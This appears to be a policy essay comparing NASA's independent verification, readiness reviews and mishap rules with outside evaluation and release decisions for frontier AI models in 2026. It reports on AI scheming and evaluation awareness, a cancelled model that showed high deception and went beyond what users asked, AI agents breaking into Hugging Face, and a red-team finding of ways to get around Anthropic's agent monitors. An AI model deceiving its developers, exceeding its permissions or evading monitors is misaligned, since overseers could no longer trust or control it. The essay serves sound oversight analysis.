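Suppose a hypothetical check costs $2 million and finds 100 faults, each of which would cost $50,000 more to fix if found later. The check saves $5 million, or $2.50 for every dollar spent. If the developer would have found 70 of those faults just as early without the check, the saving falls to $1.5 million and the check loses money. This calculation leaves out the main reason for checking, which is to reduce the chance of losing the whole mission. On a $1 billion mission, reducing that chance by one percentage point is worth $10 million. Nobody can measure such a small change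 on a single mission, because the spacecraft either works or fails.

In 1999 James Arthur of Virginia Tech and colleagues reported from a controlled experiment that independent verification and validation (IV&V) led developers to find faults earlier, remove them in less time and produce more robust software. This is better evidence than a count of faults because it includes a comparison without IV&V, but the experiment was far smaller than a spacecraft project.

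A second check is most valuable when the checkers make different mistakes from the developers. If developers miss 10 percent of serious faults, checkers miss 30 percent, and the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, both groups will miss only 3 percent. If the checkers miss every fault that the developers missed, 10 percent will remain undetected, the same as without a second check.

In 1986 Nancy Leveson and John Knight published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Checkers who work apart from the developers therefore also need different methods, which is why IEEE 1012 counts technical independence separately.

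### Advisers who cannot stop a launch

NASA also has standing reviewers from outside the agency. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, a year after a fire on the launch pad killed three Apollo astronauts. The panel can recommend a delay but can't order one. Its members visit NASA's centres and contractors, hold public meetings and send an annual report to the Administrator and Congress.

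In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just finished his term as the panel's chair, told a congressional subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. His warning changed little. NASA lost Columbia less than ten months later, though Blomberg had mainly been concerned about postponed upgrades and ageing equipment and did not predict the foam strike.

The panel's members also depended on the agency they were reviewing, because the NASA Administrator appoints them. In 2001 NASA replaced five of the nine members. Some of those replaced later said NASA wanted to silence their criticism, while NASA said it wanted to bring in new people. After the Columbia accident, critics faulted the panel for having too little influence, and all nine members resigned in September 2003. NASA then appointed a new panel.

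The panel has had more effect by making problems public. In February 2020 one of its members, Paul Hill, disclosed at a public meeting that Starliner's first flight had had a second software error, which could have made the service module hit the capsule. NASA and Boeing had not announced the error, but they confirmed it the next day and answered reporters' questions about Boeing's testing.

### Why testing the finished model may be too late

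IV&V analysts start work at the requirements stage, while outside evaluators of AI models have usually started near the end of training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection only if it is so good at choosing when to misbehave that testers never catch it, and its reasoning is too obscure for them to work out what it would do in other situations. A model halfway through training may still lack one of these abilities. For example, it might write openly that it plans to give the answer its grader wants so that training won't change its goals. By the end of training, it might have the same plan but no longer write it down.

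Developers can unintentionally make this worse. If they notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, they may remove the goal behind it or only the visible sign of that goal. Each repair may be sensible, but after many repairs, evaluators can learn less about the model from a clean final test.

Some evidence suggests that relevant behaviour changes during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one phase of training. This supports looking at earlier checkpoints, but the remarks became more common over time, so the experiment does not show a warning sign disappearing. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain but argues that the possibility alone justifies the extra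 checks.

One proposal would give outside evaluators three levels of access. They could test checkpoints from throughout training, inspect the training data and the tasks on which the developer rewarded the model, or review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Each level provides information that the others can't. For instance, a test may show that a checkpoint deceives its graders, but only the training data can show whether the developer had been rewarding it for doing so.

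This kind of testing would take place during the model's training, so Apollo expects that it would not delay releases. This would remove much of the schedule pressure on a final test. However, a serious finding would still take time to understand and fix, and the launch date might already have been chosen by then.

Apollo Research also argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it took place during development. Evaluators can study such risks only if they can see how a company uses and monitors its models before release.

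### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that changing a single software setting could disguise where an agent's traffic came from. A bug left some agents' calls to helper agents completely unmonitored. Simple jailbreaks also worked well against the monitors. Anthropic acted quickly on some of these findings.

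This small exercise is good evidence for embedded evaluators, because METR could not have found such faults by prompting a model from outside. Like IV&V analysts, the evaluator examined both what each piece did and how the pieces connected.

For the next visit, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, too many to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

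In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the team's reports, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September.

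Charnock and colleagues compare these plans with inspection in older industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them between plants so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Inspectors in both industries have legal powers and a government salary, whereas an AI evaluator's powers and pay depend on its contract with the developer.

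OpenAI soon began to set out the terms it wanted, listing four areas for assessment and seven principles, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Software companies expect the same for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. This reason for delaying publication is weaker when evaluators find that a company tested a model too little, because attackers can't exploit that finding directly.

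### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task.

Apollo is to assess four claims about whether models try to undermine their developer's control: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources.

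Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, much as IV&V analysts check a developer's tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused.

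Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is closer to a contractor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

#### Limits on access

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

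OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A company has reasons for such limits, because a few sentences about how it trains a model can be valuable to a competitor.

An employee who thinks a test was rushed may not want the company to know about talking to an outside evaluator. An evaluator who can speak only to people approved by managers may never hear of an objection, just as the officials who approved Challenger's launch never did.

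#### Limits on publication

Apollo and Transluce control the text of their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. In Apollo's case, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Both groups can explain how the removals affected their findings.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model, and the most serious recent incidents involved models in development, so the public may not learn about the results that matter most. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the full findings. This gives Transluce a more direct route to a decision than NASA's advisory panel has.

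### Apollo's complaint

The first open dispute came within three weeks. In early December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

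OpenAI's announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support, because it divided the work into two stages and promised access to several models, including unreleased ones, for the first stage. An assessment of part of one model's training could provide evidence about Apollo's first claim, but almost none about whether models had misbehaved during internal use. OpenAI may intend to provide more access later, or the two sides may have understood the agreement differently from the start. Apollo would also benefit from wider access.

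Apollo Research could complain because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new right lets readers discount a weak assessment, but it doesn't make the assessment stronger. Before the pilot, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

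IV&V handles disputes about scope better. NASA's analysts choose which software to examine, and a project manager who disagrees has to take the matter to someone else. OpenAI, by contrast, makes the first decision about the scope of its own examination. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but its pilot lasts six weeks, and a slow appeal could use up much of that time.

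### Auditors and government testers

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

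An auditor usually checks whether a company has followed its rules, while an evaluator checks how the model behaves. If a company's policy allows one week of safety testing, the company will pass the audit by testing for one week. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's requirements. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer.

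Government testers depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies".

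A government may have good security reasons to examine a powerful model before sharing it with an ally. But if the release date is fixed, each day the British testers wait for the Americans to finish leaves them one day less for their own tests. Giving both teams the model at the same time would avoid the delay, and each might find faults that the other missed.

It is also unclear how far US testers can replace AISI. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

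### Scoring the arrangements

The table rates each arrangement on the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012. The ratings are judgements based on the published terms, and they don't measure how much of a system the checkers can see.

| Checker | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's IV&V analysts | High: own analysts and tools | High: they choose what to examine | High: the project doesn't control their budget |
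| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Partial: own judgement, mostly NASA's evidence | Partial: NASA appoints it, but it reports to Congress | Partial: NASA pays its costs |
| METR at OpenAI | High: own searches and experiments | Partial: free to set priorities within one training run | High: METR takes no payment for evaluations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | High: own tests | Low to partial: the scope is in dispute | Partial: OpenAI supplies computing, but Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest |
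| Transluce at OpenAI | High: own tools as well as OpenAI's records | Partial: OpenAI approves staff and extra access | Mostly high: no payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | High: own methods | Low: it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Doubtful: it resembles a supplier |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Too early to rate | Too early to rate | Low: the companies hire them |
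| AISI | High: own tests | Partial: it needs access from developers | High: the British government pays |

The AI evaluators do well on technical independence, and several also do well on financial independence. They are weakest on managerial independence, where NASA's analysts have the most protection. Anthropic's arrangement could score higher than OpenAI's if Anthropic keeps Amodei's promise of continuous access and narrow limits on redaction, but both arrangements are voluntary.

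An evaluator that refuses payment can still have an incentive to please the developer. If it wants to be invited back, it has a reason to avoid disputes over access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI has not yet settled the details. NASA's rules give its analysts more security, because a project that must have IV&V can't drop it after an unwelcome report.

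## Readiness reviews and the power to delay

An outside evaluator can report that a model needs another two weeks of testing, but only someone with authority over the release can grant the extra time. NASA makes this kind of decision at a readiness review, which mainly serves to show a project's unfinished work to people who can postpone the launch. The review seldom uncovers new faults.

### How a readiness review works

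NASA writes two lists of criteria for each review. The entrance criteria cover what a project must bring to the meeting, such as the results of its planned tests and answers to questions from earlier reviews. The success criteria cover what the reviewers must agree on before the project can go ahead, for example that the ground team is ready and the remaining risk is acceptable.

Separate lists help when a project is late. A project that hasn't finished its tests fails the entrance criteria, so the reviewers can turn it away without having to show that anything is wrong with the spacecraft. The burden of proof then falls on the people who want to launch, which is where Thiokol's engineers thought it belonged in 1986.

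Few projects reach a readiness review with everything finished. Each unfinished task becomes an open item with a person responsible for it and a deadline. If the report on a heater test is missing, the reviewers may let preparations continue on condition that engineers deliver it before the countdown. If a test of the landing engines is missing and there is no time to run it before launch, the reviewers have to accept the risk openly or postpone.

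For crewed flights, NASA also asks the managers responsible for the vehicle, crew and ground systems to sign a certificate of flight readiness. Each confirms that their part of the mission is ready, apart from any listed exceptions, and investigators can later see who accepted what. On launch day, the launch director asks each team for a "go" or "no go". The rocket supplier and the officials who protect the public around the launch site can also stop a countdown, and they don't report to the project's manager.

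A readiness review can fail even when it has the power to delay a launch. In October 2002, a few weeks after foam had hit one of the shuttle's boosters, managers at the next flight's readiness review accepted an argument that the foam posed no new danger, without requiring a test of what it could do to a wing. Columbia launched two months later and broke up during reentry because foam had damaged its wing at liftoff.

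### Three missions that waited

The Mars '98 program had no money to wait for another launch window, so its managers cut the remaining work. NASA has since postponed three planetary missions by a year or more when they were not ready.

#### Mars Science Laboratory

In December 2008, NASA postponed the launch of the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, from autumn 2009 to 2011. The main problem was the actuators, the motors and gearboxes that turn the wheels and move the robotic arm. Engineers had wanted a new type that could run in the Martian cold without heaters, but it wore out too soon in tests. They went back to a more conventional design, and those actuators arrived late. NASA's managers said they could not shorten the schedule any further without giving up essential testing.

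They expected the delay to add about $400 million. Curiosity landed in August 2012 and has far outlasted its planned two-year mission.

Even with two extra years, the team was short of time. In February 2011, nine months before launch, the project still had about 1,200 open reports of problems and failures, according to NASA's inspector general. The team also postponed some of the surface software until after launch and installed it once the rover had landed. Like an AI developer, the team could finish part of its product later, as long as the landing worked.

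#### InSight

The InSight lander was due to leave for Mars in March 2016 with a very sensitive seismometer, built under the direction of the French space agency, to detect marsquakes. The instrument's sensors needed a vacuum, and the metal sphere around them leaked. Engineers repaired the leak, but in December 2015 the sphere leaked again in a test at −45 °C. NASA called off the launch and assigned JPL to redesign the sphere.

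InSight launched in May 2018 after a delay that added about $154 million to its cost, and its seismometer recorded more than 1,300 quakes. A second instrument, a probe designed to hammer itself several metres into the ground, never got much below the surface because the soil didn't grip it as expected. Engineers used the delay to repair a fault they had already found, but they didn't discover the probe's problem because they hadn't thought to test for it.

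#### Psyche

Of the three, Psyche is the closest to a release that is complete except for testing. NASA had planned to launch the spacecraft toward a metal-rich asteroid in the late summer of 2022. Its steering software and the simulators for testing that software arrived late, and a compatibility problem between them held up the work until May. In June, NASA gave up the launch window because the team had run out of time to check the software, although nobody had found a flaw that would have doomed the mission.

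Thomas Young, who had led the panel on the Mars failures of 1999, also led the independent review of this delay. His board again found that JPL had taken on more work than its experienced staff could handle. Psyche launched in October 2023 and will reach the asteroid in 2029, more than three years later than planned.

This also disrupted other missions. NASA postponed VERITAS, a mission to Venus, by at least three years, partly to free staff at JPL. Two small probes called Janus, which were to share Psyche's rocket, could not reach their target asteroids with the new launch date, so NASA put them into storage.

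| Mission | Launch: planned, actual | What was not ready | Approximate added cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Science Laboratory | 2009, 2011 | Actuators and the tests that depended on them | $400 million | Landed and worked for years |
| InSight | 2016, 2018 | Vacuum sphere of the seismometer | $154 million | Seismometer worked, heat probe did not |
| Psyche | 2022, 2023 | Verification of the steering software | $200 million | Still on its way |

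#### Was the wait worth it?

If a successful mission is worth *V* and a delay costs *D*, the delay pays for itself when it raises the chance of success by more than *D/V*. NASA had budgeted $675 million for InSight. If success was worth at least that much, an increase of 23 percentage points was enough to justify the delay. The actual increase was almost certainly larger, because a leaking sphere would have ruined the main instrument.

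Psyche's delay cost about $200 million, a similar share of the mission's original $985 million budget, but its benefit is much harder to judge. NASA had to decide without knowing whether the untested software had a serious fault. If it had one like Starliner's clock error, the delay may have saved the mission. If it had none, NASA spent the money on confirming that.

These three cases can't show how often waiting works, because all three are missions that NASA postponed and later launched. Mars Science Laboratory and InSight could hardly have launched on time, since essential hardware was unfinished or broken. In 2020 the European Space Agency and its Russian partner postponed the launch of Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover by two years to finish testing, including tests of the parachutes. Russia then invaded Ukraine, Europe ended the partnership, and the rover still hasn't flown. A project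 can also slip for years without a known problem being fixed, as Starliner did.

### What AI developers require before a release

The release process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) resembles a readiness review in several ways. OpenAI runs automated tests of a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper evaluation, such as attacks by human experts.

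If a model crosses the "High" threshold in one of these areas, OpenAI also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards, and the company's leaders then decide.

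The framework sets no minimum testing time. It provides for outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and if such evaluation is "available and feasible". A hurried team could therefore comply by running short automated tests and truthfully reporting that they found little. At a NASA review, by contrast, a project team must account for each test in a plan it wrote long before.

#### The "Critical" threshold

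OpenAI set a stricter rule for models that reach its highest threshold, "Critical". It must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, still described a revised framework as future work. On 1 September the company declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The April 2025 version of the framework appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. The company therefore worked out what a Critical model needs while its first one was waiting for release, much as if a spacecraft project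 had written its success criteria during the review.

Whether OpenAI halted development as the rule requires depends on when the rule began to apply. After its two-week training pause, the company continued smaller experiments under tighter controls. It restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it publicly confirmed the Critical rating.

Some of these promises have more force under California's SB 53, which allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. That document is its official safety framework under SB 53, so a commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not carry the same legal force.

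#### If a rival moves first

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause letting OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival's less careful release drew criticism when the company introduced it. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

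The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but how much it does so depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored from 1 to 10 and OpenAI normally required an 8. If a rival released a model with a 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to a 4. If both companies had the same clause, neither could go below the other, so they could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI's standards can fall, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions have been met.

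Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew this promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In August, Anthropic concluded that the safeguards described in its latest risk report made a pause unnecessary.

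The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's argument is sound if the developer that pauses is more careful than the ones that continue, and if no other developer also pauses. But it gives every company a reason to continue, since each can believe that it is the careful one. NASA's criteria make no exception for competition, so Psyche's steering software would still have needed checking even if another country had launched an untested asteroid probe in 2022.

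### Releases held back in 2026

#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first announced that it was slowing the model down. The company had not given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days the slowdown added. OpenAI said it used the time partly to move high-risk work into environments with less internet access and to begin monitoring every internal use of Astra that involved tools.

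Staff were expected to pause the activity if the monitor raised a serious alarm and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI let Astra's release date slip, whereas in 2024 it had kept GPT-4o's date and shortened the tests. The company also had its own reasons to be careful, since its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told reporters that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He thought how long such efforts last would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify that a model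 is aligned.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up more a few weeks later, when it confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The confirmation came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had been expected to make several announcements (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

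After the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a release even when other results looked good. The cancellation is good evidence that it meant this. But deception is not one of the three areas in which the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for release. Outsiders don't know what score GPT-6.1 Astra needed or how far short it fell, so they couldn't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the next model.

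Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for cancelling the model but objected that a private company was making the decision alone. He also doubted that OpenAI had staged the cancellation to make its technology seem powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI kept the base model and planned to build later versions on it. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, it published the system card for GPT-6.2, which in effect replaced the cancelled release. That gap is short by NASA's standards but long in a market where leading developers release models every month or two.

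How OpenAI used those weeks matters more than how many there were. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). He wanted evidence that the improvement holds on other tests. InSight's engineers could confirm their repair by cooling the new sphere and measuring the leak, whereas an AI developer has to show that a model has become more honest in situations nobody has tried.

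#### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's delay came much earlier in a model's life. On 30 November, Dario Amodei revealed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September call for slower AI development.

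*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the pause. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. The nearest equivalent in spaceflight is a review before construction begins. A delay at this stage is easier to accept than one just before launch, because the project has spent less and has no finished product waiting to earn money. Pausing an AI project this early also protects against dangers during training and internal use, which a check just before release can't do.

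Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's steps welcome but insufficient because he thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. Six weeks may still be enough for Anthropic's more modest stated aim of fixing a particular security weakness.

### Who pays for waiting

NASA buys spacecraft for its own use, so it didn't lose customers when it postponed Psyche, though it had to find more money and disappoint the scientists on other missions. The asteroid will be just as scientifically valuable in 2029, whereas an AI model loses value as rivals improve theirs.

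Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay halves a three-month lead and puts a company that was only one month ahead behind its competitor.

The evidence that customers punish delay is still thin. Jackson reported that some users responded to the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra by promising on social media to switch to Anthropic, but that doesn't show they cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and a company with no strong model already on the market would have more to lose from a delay.

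After the Apollo launch-pad fire of January 1967, NASA flew no crew for about 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, even though it was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* argues that this pause helped NASA win, and that the Soviets lost because they did not stop after their own failures.

A Soviet cosmonaut died in April 1967 when his spacecraft crashed, and the Soviet Union then flew no crew for 18 months. NASA therefore lost little of its position in the race during its own long pause, because its rival was grounded for most of the same period. NASA also changed its planned sequence, though the essay claims that Apollo skipped no step. When the lunar module was late in 1968, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one, partly because it feared the Soviets would get there first. The Apollo case supports a coordinated pause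 better than it supports the idea that a company can safely wait alone.

### Minimum testing periods

A law or a shared standard could stop companies from competing by testing less. The rules and proposals so far differ in length and in what they guarantee.

| Rule or proposal | Period | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 working days (four weeks), as reported in the essay on Apollo | Time for outside evaluation, under a voluntary code |
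| US framework under a June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary access for the government |
| Proposal in the essay on Apollo | At least 60 working days (twelve weeks), and longer for more capable models | Time for outside evaluators, required by law |

The first two periods are almost the same length, but the European figure is a minimum, while the US framework asks for at most 30 days, so a company could give the government three days and still comply. Access to a model also doesn't include the right to stop its release. When officials briefed companies on the US framework in August, Axios reported that basic questions remained open, including how long a review would take and who would have access to the models.

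European authorities have stronger powers. In August 2026 the EU gained the power to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Even so, the essay on Apollo found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days.

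A minimum testing period doesn't guarantee good tests. A developer could give evaluators twelve weeks with a poor version of the model, too little computing power or no one to answer their questions. NASA holds a mission until it meets its criteria, however long that takes. Helen Toner drew a similar distinction when she praised OpenAI's pause in August. She argued that pacing AI development means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay can do this. But there are not yet agreed criteria for AI as precise as those for spacecraft. A fixed period is a crude substitute, but outsiders can easily check whether a company followed it.

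The essay also proposes an independent body that could halt a model's progress until the model met defined criteria. This would come closer to a readiness review than a waiting period does, but someone would first have to write the criteria.

### Would common rules solve the problem?

A common minimum testing period would remove most of the advantage of hurrying. Suppose one developer would have allowed 50 working days for outside testing and its rival only five. If both had to allow 60, the first would wait ten days longer and the second 55, so the rival would lose the nine weeks it would have gained by testing less. Both would release later, but neither would fall behind the other because of the delay.

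People who run the leading companies have asked for rules of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted the companies' own frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the danger of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, which include testing and auditing, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

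Their support is also a reason for suspicion. A large company can sell its previous model while the new one waits, but a start-up with a single product may have no income for those twelve weeks. Established companies can also afford the lawyers and test engineers that new rules require, and their experts would probably help to write them. Barez, who favours independent oversight, warned that companies might capture the regulation for their own benefit. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train, and by having outsiders set the standards.

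Another objection is that waiting holds back useful work. Pachocki himself thought the strongest argument for quickly training smarter models was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. A model that finds security flaws can help software owners repair them, and delaying its release leaves those flaws open longer. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to widen access for defenders later. Regulators could partly meet the objection in a similar way, by allowing defenders early use while testing for general release continued.

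Rules also work only on the companies they cover. Amodei estimated that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A twelve-week minimum in the United States alone would use up between a quarter and almost half of that lead. If companies trained their next model while evaluators tested the current one, each public release would come twelve weeks later than it otherwise would, but the delays would not add up.

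Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Lifland starts from the same short US lead but argues that the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down alone, so it should pause and try to negotiate an international agreement with China. They disagree mostly about how many years of safety work remain. If a few extra weeks of testing per model are enough, the United States could require them without China's agreement and keep most of its lead.

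Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in healthcare at the University of Sheffield, thought the debate about speed focused on the wrong question. Reacting to the cancelled release, he complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and he called for enforceable limits set by governments. NASA's delays support him in one respect. The agency postponed Psyche because it had defined what the mission had to verify before launch and the team had not finished, not because it wanted to build spacecraft more slowly.

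## Public investigation of failures

Most systems that miss one test still work, so managers who skip a test usually face no consequences. When a system fails, investigators can review the test plan and publish what they find. Managers who expect this have a reason to run the test, or at least to write down why they dropped it.

### How NASA investigates a mishap

NASA calls an accident a mishap and classifies it by injury and direct cost. *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk* (French, 2021) gives the thresholds that the agency teaches its staff. A Type A mishap, the most serious class, involves a death or permanent total disability, the loss of a vehicle, out-of-control flight, or a direct cost of at least $2 million. Type B starts at $500,000, Type C at $50,000 and Type D at $20,000. A close call is an event that costs less than these but could have become a mishap.

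Under an earlier edition of NASA's mishap rules (NASA, 2006), the responsible manager adds up the cost of a mishap, and the local safety office reviews the figure. A first estimate is due within 24 hours. The total must include costs paid by an insurer or a contractor. A mission that fails before completing its main task also counts as a mishap, even if nobody is hurt.

The rules are meant not to discourage testing. Engineers who break a part during a test don't have to report a mishap if they accepted the risk in writing beforehand and the damage stayed within the test. The exemption doesn't apply if the test injures someone or damages other people's property.

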